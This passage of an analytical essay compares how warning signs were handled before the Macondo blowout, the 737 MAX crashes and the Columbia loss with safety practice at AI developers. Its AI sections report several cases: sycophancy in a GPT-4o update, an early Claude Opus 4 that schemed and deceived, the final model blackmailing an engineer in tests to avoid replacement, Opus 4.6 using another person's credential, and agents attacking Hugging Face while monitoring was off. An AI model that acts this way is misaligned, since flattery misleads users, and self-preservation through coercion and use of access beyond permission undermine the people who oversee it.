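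Most wells end safely, as Gerard's figure shows, and that includes many on which somebody took a shortcut. Some of BP's choices were also normal. Before the blowout, for example, the industry did not generally treat a lockdown sleeve, which fixes the casing to the wellhead, as a safety barrier during drilling. But many of the 42,000 wells were in shallower water, and there had been smaller blowouts. The regulator studied the ones that occurred between 1992 and 2006 and found that poor cementing was one of the main factors. The total also does not show how many crews made as many compromises on one well as BP's did.

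The cement job shows how defensible decisions can together increase risk. The rock at the bottom of the well had already cracked once, so BP's engineers tried to keep the pressure on it low. They circulated only about 350 barrels of mud before cementing, although a full cleaning would have taken 2,760. They pumped the cement slowly and used only about 60 barrels. The cement was meant to reach 500 feet above the highest layer of oil and gas, which met the regulator's requirement but was half the height in BP's own guidelines. They also chose a cement lightened with nitrogen bubbles, which BP had rarely used for this purpose in the Gulf.

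Protecting the rock is enough to explain each choice, without a cost motive. But most of the choices made it more likely that mud would contaminate the cement or remain in gaps beside it. BP then relied mainly on a check for leaks into the rock to decide whether to run the log. This check was a poor test for the mud problems that the engineers' choices had made more likely, though it was a good test for the leaks they had worked to avoid.

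In an invented example, a well has four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, so all four fail together in one well in 10,000. Four managers then each approve a change that doubles the chance of a different safeguard failing. Each manager can truthfully say that their change only doubled the risk and that three other safeguards remained. Together, the changes make all four fail in one well in 625, which is 16 times as often.

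Somebody needed to keep a list of the safeguards already weakened and judge every new request against it. Reviewing each request more strictly might not have helped, because each might still have passed. BP changed its plan for leaving the well several times between April 12 and April 20, and the commission found no evidence of a formal risk assessment for those changes.

This also affects how much blame individuals deserve. Gagliano's model was a warning sign because it existed before the blowout and reached people who could act on it. Nobody put together the full combination of compromises until afterwards, so it was not a warning sign. It would be hindsight to judge an engineer who made one of the nine decisions as if he had seen the whole table. It is fairer to ask BP's managers why no one was responsible for compiling the table.

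Boeing's case is different because several of its decisions depended on the same pilot-training target, so Boeing could have found the problem by questioning that target.

### Safety budgets at AI developers

At AI developers, shortcuts can involve computing power as well as money and staff. Chips used for safety research can't be used at the same time to train the next model or serve customers. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly rejected its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

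Leike's statement is good evidence that the team was short of computing power. It is less certain that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company had set no yearly amount and dissolved the team with about three years left. The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which would have become a smaller share as the company acquired more chips. OpenAI plausibly preferred to use the computing power for products, but this is an inference.

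Staff numbers are even harder to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left. People resign for many reasons, and their departures save the company money only if it does not replace them.

A weakened test is closer to the definition of a shortcut. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to test how dangerous they could become if someone deliberately trained them for misuse. This requires expert staff, new data and computing power. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had done it only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. Four months later, OpenAI ran such tests on a model it was about to let anyone download. The newspaper's report did not prove that OpenAI had limited the earlier testing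 because of cost.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring was not running during the July evaluations in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the company moved resources to safety in August. The missing monitoring does not by itself show that anyone was trying to save money. Developers do not routinely publish how much computing power their safety teams receive, so outsiders cannot check whether an increase lasts.

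The parallel at AI developers is so far only partial. Some safety work has reportedly been under-resourced, but no published internal document shows staff weighing a particular safeguard against its cost, as Boeing's presentations do. Such documents could well exist, because developers do measure how much computing power safeguards use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that filters for dangerous requests and answers increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7%. Anthropic introduced filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If a developer later removed a filter to recover that computing power, its records would probably show both the safeguard and the saving.

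## Test results and anomalies that were explained away

A bad test result that somebody recorded and then discounted is harder for an auditor to find than a skipped test, because the paperwork shows that the test took place.

Bad results went unheeded in three ways before these failures. Sometimes people with authority decided that a result did not matter. Sometimes a team found a harmless explanation or changed the test so that the result counted as a pass. Sometimes the result never reached the person making the decision. A manager who overrules a result is responsible for that decision, but if the result never arrived, the fault lies with whoever should have passed it on, or with the organisation if it gave nobody that job.

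### The test pilot who took ten seconds

A runaway stabilizer is a fault in which an electric motor suddenly drives the stabilizer towards one end of its travel. FAA guidance presumes that pilots will recognise and respond to the fault within four seconds. Boeing assumed they would react just as quickly if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down.

In late 2012 two Boeing test pilots tried this in a simulator, during a steadily tightening turn. One, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA uses that word for failures likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. In a November 1 email, an engineer asked whether Boeing could rate the failure one step lower, as hazardous, because trained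 pilots would react quickly enough, or whether it should "step up to catastrophic" because some would not.

FAA guidance does not allow the failure of a single part to cause a catastrophe, so the higher rating would have made it hard to justify running MCAS from one sensor. Boeing used the lower rating. Between 2015 and 2018, it issued six internal documents on MCAS, called coordination sheets, which gave four seconds as a typical pilot reaction time and described a reaction of more than ten seconds as catastrophic. Their wording hardly changed, although in 2016 Boeing let MCAS move the stabilizer more than four times as far.

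The ARs had prepared, reviewed, approved or received these sheets but never reported the result to the FAA, and Boeing told the committee it could find no record of having shared them. Michael Teal, who approved the more powerful MCAS, said he learned of the result only while preparing for his 2020 interview with the committee. He added that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene, although the pilot in the simulator did intervene, but too late.

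With a sample of only two pilots, the slow reaction might have been a fluke, but the four-second assumption had even less evidence to support it. The international panel that reviewed the certification found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not examined how pilots would cope with the other alerts that a failed angle-of-attack sensor could set off.

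The FAA's calculations after the Lion Air crash show how much the missing result could have mattered. In December 2018 its staff estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the 737 MAX keep flying. At the predicted rate, the few hundred aircraft then in service had roughly a 2% chance of another crash before July.

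That figure rises in proportion to the share of pilots who react too slowly. If the share were one in two, as in Boeing's simulator, the same calculation would give about one expected crash by July. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March. Two pilots are too few to estimate a rate, but an analyst who knew about the slow pilot would have had good reason to doubt the figure of one in 100.

Another Boeing test result reached people who could act on it, and they overruled it. On June 13, 2016, a test pilot flying at low speed found MCAS working against his adjustments to the stabilizer. One of the test pilots filed a formal problem report. A week later an engineer wrote that he did not think it was a safety matter, except that a pilot who fought MCAS might eventually find the stabilizer far out of position. At a review meeting on June 22, participants chose an "easy fix" to the angle at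 which MCAS switched on. They also discussed what a falsely high AOA reading would do and saw no need for a redesign. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had judged crews able to manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques.

The engineer's exception closely matches what happened to Lion Air flight 610. In 2016 it was half a sentence in a discussion of certification requirements, and a reader who knows about the crash will give it more weight than his colleagues could have. Still, his colleagues had a flight-test result and did not test a false reading combined with repeated activation in a simulator.

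### Foam that was not supposed to fall

NASA originally specified that no debris should come off the critical zone of the shuttle's external tank. Engineers designed the orbiter's tiles and wing panels for impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear the orbiter for launch if they had known what the tank would shed.

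The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographs of foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. NASA had always budgeted for replacing tiles, so its staff came to treat foam as a maintenance problem that lengthened the time between flights.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp. The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with images good enough to check, or about 10%, including Columbia's last. Before that launch in January 2003, NASA knew of only four earlier losses. Its staff had overlooked two more until the board told NASA to go through its film again.

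NASA could declare such a surprise an In-Flight Anomaly, which a named part of the organisation then had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. After the first known loss of bipod foam, in 1983, staff closed the anomaly once they had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork did not mention correcting the foam loss. In 1992 a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the matter by calling the damage an accepted risk, and another by deciding that foam loss was not a safety issue. These verdicts contradict each other, because an accepted risk is still a safety issue.

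NASA also labeled foam strikes "in-family", its term for problems that staff had seen before and believed they understood. But staff did not know why the foam fell or what a large piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

In October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off, a piece of foam of about 240 cubic inches broke off the left bipod ramp and dented the ring that joined a booster to the tank. Managers had declared an anomaly after every earlier bipod loss they knew of. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), in its comparison of the Challenger and Columbia disasters, found that this time they assigned only an "action", a lower category, and later postponed its deadline until after Columbia's flight.

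The argument for continuing to fly was that the tank hadn't changed and that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham reread this argument and emailed her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She was right, because most of those flights had no known loss of foam from the bipod, so they gave little evidence of how dangerous such a loss was. There had been six harmless bipod losses in a row, counting two that NASA had missed. Even if each had a one in five chance of destroying the orbiter, all six would be harmless about a quarter of the time.

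### Crater

After the foam hit Columbia, engineers at Boeing, a shuttle contractor, tried to estimate the damage with a formula called Crater. It predicted how deeply a piece of debris would penetrate a tile:

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρ_P is its density. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments, so the formula might not work for debris unlike the pieces tested.

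The largest test pieces were 3 cubic inches. Boeing's analysts estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. The engineer who ran Crater had been trained on it but had used it only twice, and he had reservations about applying it to such a large piece. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and the more experienced engineers in California were not directly involved.

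The Crater formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which, if correct, meant hot gas might reach the aluminium during re-entry. The engineers discounted the result for two reasons. In earlier tests Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris actually made, and the formula ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason was valid but limited. The first was true only of small debris. The team used Crater's good record within its tested range to dismiss a result from outside that range, where the board noted that nobody knew how accurate the formula was.

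For the wing panels, the team used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It indicated that debris would break through if it hit at more than 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam hit a wing panel at 21 degrees. The team judged that even this would not make a hole, because foam is lighter than ice. Some engineers were uneasy about that judgement, but nobody analysed the panels further, and the team never fully explained its assumptions to the managers. Engineers had also asked for images of the wing, which could have replaced much of this guesswork.

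Foam strikes were common, so one alone was a weak warning sign. The strike in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, was a stronger sign because it was the first known loss of bipod foam in a decade and left visible damage. Crater's result is hard to rate because it was alarming and broadly correct, but the tool was too unreliable to confirm or rule out serious damage. The sensible response was to look for better evidence.

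### The pressure that kept coming back

On the afternoon of April 20, 2010, the crew of Deepwater Horizon set up the negative-pressure test at the Macondo well. They pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the heavy mud up past the blowout preventer, then closed a thick rubber ring in the preventer around the pipe. The ring was supposed to shield the well from the weight of the mud in the riser, which connected the seabed to the rig. The crew could then open the drill pipe at the top, let the pressure out and close the pipe again. If the well was sealed, the pressure would fall to zero and stay there.

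The national commission on the spill reconstructed the readings, in pounds per square inch (psi).

| Attempt | Lowest pressure after opening | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| First, on the drill pipe | 266 psi | Rose to 1,262 psi |
| Second, on the drill pipe | 0 psi | Rose to at least 773 psi |
| Third, on the drill pipe | 0 psi | Rose to 1,400 psi |
| Fourth, on the kill line | 0 psi | No flow for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi |

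The crew had a good reason to set aside the first attempt, because the fluid level in the riser was dropping, which meant that fluid was leaking down past the rubber ring. They closed the ring more tightly, refilled the riser and tried again. On the next two attempts the pressure fell to zero as it should, but each time it rose again after they closed the pipe, which meant that something was pushing fluid into the well.

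People on the rig floor discussed the 1,400 psi reading. BP's two representatives, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, said that Jason Anderson, a senior member of Transocean's crew, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud in the riser pressed on the rubber ring and the ring passed the pressure on to the fluid below. Anderson died in the explosion, so his explanation is known only through others, including Kaluza and Vidrine, who had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

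The bladder effect theory does not fit the readings, though it was plausible at first glance because there was heavy mud above the ring and the ring had recently leaked. A bulging ring could squeeze the fluid below it only slightly, so the pressure would not keep building up again after a little fluid was let out. A bladder effect would also have raised the pressure everywhere below the ring, including in the kill line, a separate pipe that ran from the rig to the same space. The commission's chief counsel reported that every industry expert his team consulted rejected the theory.

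The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, where the pressure stayed at zero, which on its own was a pass. But the kill line and the drill pipe led to the same place, so their pressures should have matched, and the drill pipe had read 1,400 psi. At least one of them had to be blocked or wrongly connected. The commission's investigators thought the thick fluid BP had made from leftover materials might have clogged the kill line. Nobody on the rig reconciled the two readings before BP's representatives accepted the zero reading, which allowed work to continue.

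At 8:52 p.m., when the crew was already replacing mud with seawater, Vidrine discussed the test by phone with Mark Hafle, a BP engineer on shore. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line, but neither man stopped the work. Judge Carl Barbier gave this call considerable weight when he ruled in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent.

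The regulator did not require a negative-pressure test, and neither BP nor Transocean had a standard written procedure for running one or interpreting the result. That helps explain why a confident colleague could persuade others on the rig that the test had passed. If BP had written down beforehand that any return of pressure meant a failed test, Anderson's theory would have been a reason to investigate but not to pass the test.

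### The cement laboratory

Halliburton's laboratory had produced warnings about the cement weeks earlier. The cement contained nitrogen bubbles, which must stay small and evenly spread until it hardens. If they merge, the cement can set unevenly or let gas through. Technicians check for this by letting a sample harden and comparing its density at the top and bottom.

In February 2010 Halliburton ran two such tests on an early version of the recipe, and both indicated that the foam was unstable. It sent BP one of these results on March 8, in a report attached to an email, without pointing out the problem. Another test in mid-April also failed, and the national commission did not believe Halliburton had ever told BP about it. Laboratory staff then ran the test again, but stirred the cement for longer before adding the nitrogen. This time the foam appeared stable, although Halliburton may not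 have had the result before it began pumping the cement on April 19.

Repeating a failed test under different conditions can be good practice if the new conditions are closer to those in the well, but not if they are chosen only because they produce a pass. The surviving records do not show which happened here. Chevron's laboratory could not produce a stable foam when it tested the recipe for the commission. Halliburton replied that the February tests had been preliminary and used a different mixture, and that Chevron's materials might not have matched those in the well. Even so, BP and Halliburton both had an unfavourable result for a similar cement six weeks before the blowout, and neither followed it up.

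### Which result was the strongest signal

| Result | Recorded beforehand? | Reached someone able to act? | Rarer when nothing is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's ten-second reaction | Yes, from 2012 | Not the FAA or the chief project engineer | Probably, but nobody has counted slow reactions on other aircraft |
| October 2002 foam strike | Yes | Yes | Only somewhat, since earlier losses did no serious harm |
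| Crater's prediction | Yes, during the flight | Only partly, because managers did not hear all the doubts | Unknown for debris of this size |
| Negative-pressure test | Yes, as it happened | Yes, BP's representatives | Yes, since a sealed well holds at zero |
| Cement tests | Yes, from February | BP received one of the three failures | Probably, though laboratories often reject early recipes |

The negative-pressure test on Deepwater Horizon was clearly the strongest warning. A leaking seal or a wrongly set valve can spoil the test, so one bad reading would have justified only a repeat. The crew repeated it, and pressure returned on the drill pipe every time. Waiting would also have done little harm compared with the danger, because the heavy mud was still available to hold back the oil and gas.

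Boeing's simulator result was weaker evidence, but the company had almost six years to follow it up before the first crash, whereas the Macondo crew had to interpret a confusing test in an evening. Boeing only had to decide that its result was worth checking, and it could then have timed 20 airline pilots in the simulator with the full set of alarms.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented a close counterpart in unusual detail. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users quickly noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

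*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on May 2, described what had gone wrong. The company trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it had added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new measure had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change in the update had looked useful on its own.

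Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release evaluation that measured it, although some of its researchers were already studying the problem. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

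This was an overruled result, since the testers' view reached the people deciding on the release. It passes the first two tests for a warning sign, though the only record is OpenAI's own account, given after the failure. It is weaker on the third, because experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off about many models that cause no trouble, and OpenAI has not said how often that happens. The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because a user test that rewards pleasing answers cannot detect that a model is too eager to please. Similarly, BP's check for leaks into the rock could not detect mud in the cement.

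OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the numbers looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy and let some users try new versions before the general release. It had given little notice of this update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future. The first change matters most because it gives a tester's judgement some formal standing against a favourable score, but it will work only if managers apply it when the next objection is equally vague.

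### Bad results that developers published

Developers have also released models despite unfavourable test results, which they disclosed. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, their system card included a test of factual questions about people. The older model o1 made up answers to 16% of the questions, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that the company needed more research to understand why. Google reported soon afterwards that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor on two of the company's automated safety measures, by 4.1% for text and 9.6% for prompts containing images.

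Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a more serious finding. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic did not release that version, and it judged that further training had largely corrected the problem. The final model still behaved badly in some artificial situations. In one, the model was given information that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs.

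In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes too willing to take risky actions without permission. During internal use, the model had found another person's access credential for a software site and used it, knowing whose it was. Anthropic concluded that the model's overall rate of misbehaviour was about as low as its predecessor's, and released it.

Anyone could read the test results for these releases, whereas the FAA never received Boeing's coordination sheets. Disclosure allows outsiders to object, but it does not show that a developer was right to go ahead. Artificial tests also deliberately exaggerate some dangers to provoke behaviour that would be rare in ordinary use, so a high rate of blackmail in a fictional office is poor evidence of how often it would happen in a real one.

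System cards now report so many unfavourable results that one more is weak evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous. Some signals never appear in a system card before a release, such as the alert OpenAI had in June 2026, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A published result would be much more informative if the developer had stated before the test what score would stop the release. NASA's specification allowed the tank to shed no foam, and anyone who compared it with the photographs could see that the tank did not meet it. OpenAI set no comparable limit on how often o3 could invent facts about people, so the model did not breach any limit when it did so at twice its predecessor's rate.

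## What engineers wrote and asked for internally

Engineers also had doubts that no test had settled, which investigators later found in emails and instant messages. The most quoted messages tend to be the angriest, but a message's tone is a poor indicator of how much a manager could have learned from it. Sorting the messages into technical questions, requests for action and complaints is more useful.

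A technical question is about how a part behaves in certain conditions, such as when one sensor fails. Engineers ask such questions every day in sound programmes, so a question is a warning sign only when the answer is wrong, missing or unchecked. A request for action, such as taking a photograph or stopping a production line, is easy to follow up because somebody either grants or refuses it and should have a reason. A complaint about colleagues or managers may be justified, but it does not identify what to inspect.

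Complaints also exist almost everywhere. If 2,000 people on a programme each send 20 messages a working day, they send about 10 million a year. If one message in 100,000 is a bitter complaint, an investigator can find 100 from a single year, whether or not anything is wrong with the product. Nobody has published a count of such messages in programmes that went well.

### The famous Boeing messages

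Boeing's best-known messages became public in two batches. The first, in October 2019, was an exchange from November 15, 2016, between Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, and a colleague. Forkner had found in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speeds. He wrote that it was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. Boeing gave the exchange to the Justice Department in February 2019, but the FAA did not receive it until October.

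Forkner was thinking of what he had told the FAA earlier. On March 30, 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, he had asked an FAA official for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Forkner knew about it, though his surprise in November suggests he did not. In January 2017, two months after the exchange, he reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out.

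Federal prosecutors charged Forkner in 2021 with deceiving the FAA and thereby defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed, that the simulator had been malfunctioning and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

Although the messages are therefore poor evidence of a crime, they are still good evidence that communication broke down. The pilot who dealt with the FAA on training learned of a major change by accident, more than seven months late. The FAA staff responsible for training requirements learned of it only after the Lion Air crash.

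The second batch, in January 2020, had more than 100 pages, with most of the names blacked out. In an April 2017 message, an employee called the 737 MAX an aircraft "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". An engineer who read this insult would not have known which part to examine.

Many of the other messages were about flight simulators. In February 2018 an employee reported 180 discrepancies in the simulator at London Gatwick. He said he would not put his family on an aircraft whose pilots had trained on a MAX simulator, and a colleague agreed. In April another employee described a simulator that kept pitching into a stall, a fault the team had been trying to fix for more than six months. In May someone complained that managers were "ploughing forward regardless of the danger". In context, the danger seems to have been that the simulator would fail its official qualification.

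These employees may well have been right about the simulators, but their complaints came about a year after the FAA had certified the aircraft. Resolving every complaint would have improved the simulators without changing MCAS.

### Doubts about pilot training

Forkner's messages about training are more informative, because some of them record a specific doubt and how he responded to it. In July 2014, while he and a colleague were preparing pilot checklists, Forkner suggested presenting one technique for trimming the aircraft (adjusting it to fly steadily) as a basic and intuitive skill. His colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied heavily on automation. "Probably true," Forkner answered, "but it's the box we're painted into" because of the goal of avoiding simulator training.

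That exchange is a better warning than the remark about clowns. More than four years before the first crash, an employee doubted whether pilots still had a basic skill, and Forkner did not dispute the point. Boeing later relied on a skill of the same general kind when it expected pilots to recognise and correct an MCAS failure quickly. However, the two men were discussing checklists for another system, and neither could change the training target.

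Forkner was under pressure to meet Boeing's target of training pilots without a simulator. In December 2014 he wrote that he would be blamed if Boeing missed it. After the FAA provisionally approved training without a simulator in August 2016, Boeing gave his team an award. He then discouraged airlines from adding simulator sessions. In June 2017 he told a colleague that Lion Air might want one, perhaps "because of their own stupidity", and that he was trying to find a way to avoid it.

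Lion Air showed interest in simulator training 16 months before one of its aircraft crashed. A simulator session would probably not have covered MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the manual. Forkner reported to other managers, and Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, who ran the programme, told the committee that they had not known he was pressing airlines about simulator training.

FAA staff had specific doubts as well. In May 2015 the manager of the Seattle group that would set the training requirements sent the agency's director of flight standards a memo listing six systems on the MAX that might require more training. The memo described three of them as likely or certain to need a simulator. MCAS was not on the list. The FAA later decided that Boeing had resolved all its concerns, and none of the six systems caused either crash. Even precise, well-informed doubts often turn out to be about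 something harmless or something that engineers later fix.

### The question about one sensor

On December 17, 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also an authorized representative (AR) asked in an email whether, with MCAS, the aircraft was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or the software did some checking. The FAA certified the aircraft 15 months later with MCAS still relying on one angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor.

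A colleague could have answered the question in a day by looking at the design. The answer was yes, and there was plenty of evidence that AOA sensors failed. CNN later found at least 216 reports in an FAA database, going back to 2004, of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. That total includes minor faults and isn't a rate per flight, but a designer didn't need a rate to know that a sensor would sometimes be wrong.

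The question came up again on June 15, 2016, two days after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, when another employee asked what would happen if the AOA reading was faulty. An engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That may have been true if the computer recognised the sensor as broken, but not if the sensor kept sending a wrong number, as happened in both crashes. A week later, participants in the review meeting decided against a redesign.

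Simulating MCAS with a false sensor reading would have exposed the mistake, but nobody seems to have thought either question required a test. Boeing tracked the test pilot's concern in its system for problems found in flight until someone closed the report. The sensor questions appear to have stayed in email, where a colleague's confident reply ended the discussion.

The 2015 question reached engineers who could have pursued it. It apparently did not reach Teal, who approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor. The committee did not report that the question reached the FAA. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the committee in 2019 that the email showed Boeing's engineers felt free to raise questions. He had a point, since sound programmes produce many such emails, but in a sound programme the reply would have described a second sensor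 or led someone to add one.

### Three requests for a photograph

The US military had telescopes and other equipment that could photograph Columbia in orbit, which could have given the engineers studying the foam strike evidence in place of guesses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such images during the 16-day flight.

| Date in January 2003 | Who asked | What happened |
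|---|---|---|
| 17 | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale contacted the military on January 22, and Linda Ham stopped the effort |
| 21 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, a senior NASA engineering manager | Austin asked the military what it would need, and Ham stopped this too |
| 21 | Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-led the team analysing the strike, emailed his manager, Paul Shack | Shack replied the next day that the programme was not asking for outside images |

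On the morning of January 22 the military began looking for equipment that could take images. When Ham, who led the mission management team, heard about this, she asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. None did. She did not ask the team analysing the strike. NASA cancelled the request about 90 minutes after making it.

According to notes the board obtained, Ham said that even if the images showed damage, nothing could be done about it. Managers also thought the images would be too blurred to help, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph. The board found no evidence that anyone tried to find out how good the images would be or what they would cost. NASA concluded in a study after the accident that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but possible if managers had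 discovered the damage early enough.

Rocha's team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, although it was partly a response to the other requests. A contractor's manager had said that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team wanted the images to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that the damage was bad before it could get them.

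### Rocha's unsent email

That afternoon Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned of grave hazards, asked to speak to the director of engineering before the next management meeting, and cited NASA's posters urging staff to speak up about anything unsafe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told the board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

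The two emails Rocha did send made most of the same points as the unsent one, and they reached people who could have taken the matter further. On January 21 he wrote that, without better images, the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow the range. The next morning he told his managers and other engineers that the wing panels were among the most critical places for damage.

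Rocha had another chance to get the images on January 23, when Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue them through her own department. He declined because he thought the managers would refuse without firm data. Conte and a colleague still told LeRoy Cain, the flight director for re-entry, about his concern. Cain checked, heard that the programme did not want images, and wrote that he considered the matter "a dead issue".

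Three days later, after talking to Boeing's analysts, Rocha emailed his managers that the last part of the analysis had found no threat to the flight. That part covered damage near the landing gear door rather than the front edge of the wing, and it depended on Crater, the formula that engineers were using far outside its tested range. But a manager who read the email would reasonably have thought that the team's leading sceptic was now satisfied, so it should be quoted alongside the one he did not send. When another manager asked Rocha and several colleagues on January 27 whether they accepted the conclusion, they all did, though most of the structural engineers still wanted the images.

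On January 22, Ham asked Austin whether NASA could say that falling foam was too light ever to endanger the orbiter. Austin's reply that afternoon began with "NO". He explained that foam damage could lead to structural failure during re-entry and named the wing panels as one of the critical areas. His message is a stronger warning sign than anything Rocha left unsent, because it went to the person in charge ten days before landing.

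Ham also had advice from Calvin Schomburg, whom managers regarded as an expert on the shuttle's heat protection. He expected the foam to have gouged two or three tiles and nothing worse, but he was not an expert on the wing panels. Bryan O'Connor, who had once resigned over safety and was now NASA's most senior safety official, heard about the possible image request and left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

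Requests like these seem to have been uncommon. Rocha wrote that some of the "old timers" remembered similar help with missing tiles in the early 1980s, which suggests that engineers did not ask on every flight. The images would have taken some time, because the crew would have had to turn the orbiter and interrupt experiments. The strike was unusually large, so checking it was well worth that small disruption, even to someone who did not believe that Columbia was doomed.

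### The last week at Macondo

Brian Morel, a BP engineer helping to plan the Macondo well, called it a "nightmare well" in an email on April 14, 2010, according to an Associated Press story that Crooks and Liars (2010) reposted. A congressional letter reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *BP* (2010) dates the remark to April 15. By then the well had lost mud into cracked rock and was weeks late, so BP's managers would already have known it was difficult, and the phrase didn't specify what might fail.

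Gregory Walz's message about the centralizers was much more specific. Early on April 16 he wrote to John Guide that BP had relied on computer modelling to choose its casing design and should also heed the modelling when it predicted trouble with only six centralizers. Guide was able to act on the message, although he overruled Walz, partly on technical grounds.

Another engineer, Brett Cocales, then wrote the line that critics of BP quote most: "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". His tone was careless, but the rest of his email compared two real dangers. He began by conceding that a pipe will not centre itself, even in a straight hole. He then said that he would rather repair bad cement afterwards than have the pipe get stuck on the way down, and that Guide was right about the balance of risk. He did not say how anyone would discover that the cement was bad, and four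 days later BP cancelled the test that might have helped.

Halliburton gave its strongest warning in an April 18 report, in which a computer model predicted a "SEVERE gas flow problem". The law firm Siskinds describes the report as a warning against using only six centralizers. Guide testified three months later that he had not been aware of the document, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top BP official never saw document warning about well design* (2010). If he was right, the most specific written warning of the week never reached the man who had decided on the centralizers, and a phone call about it might have been more effective.

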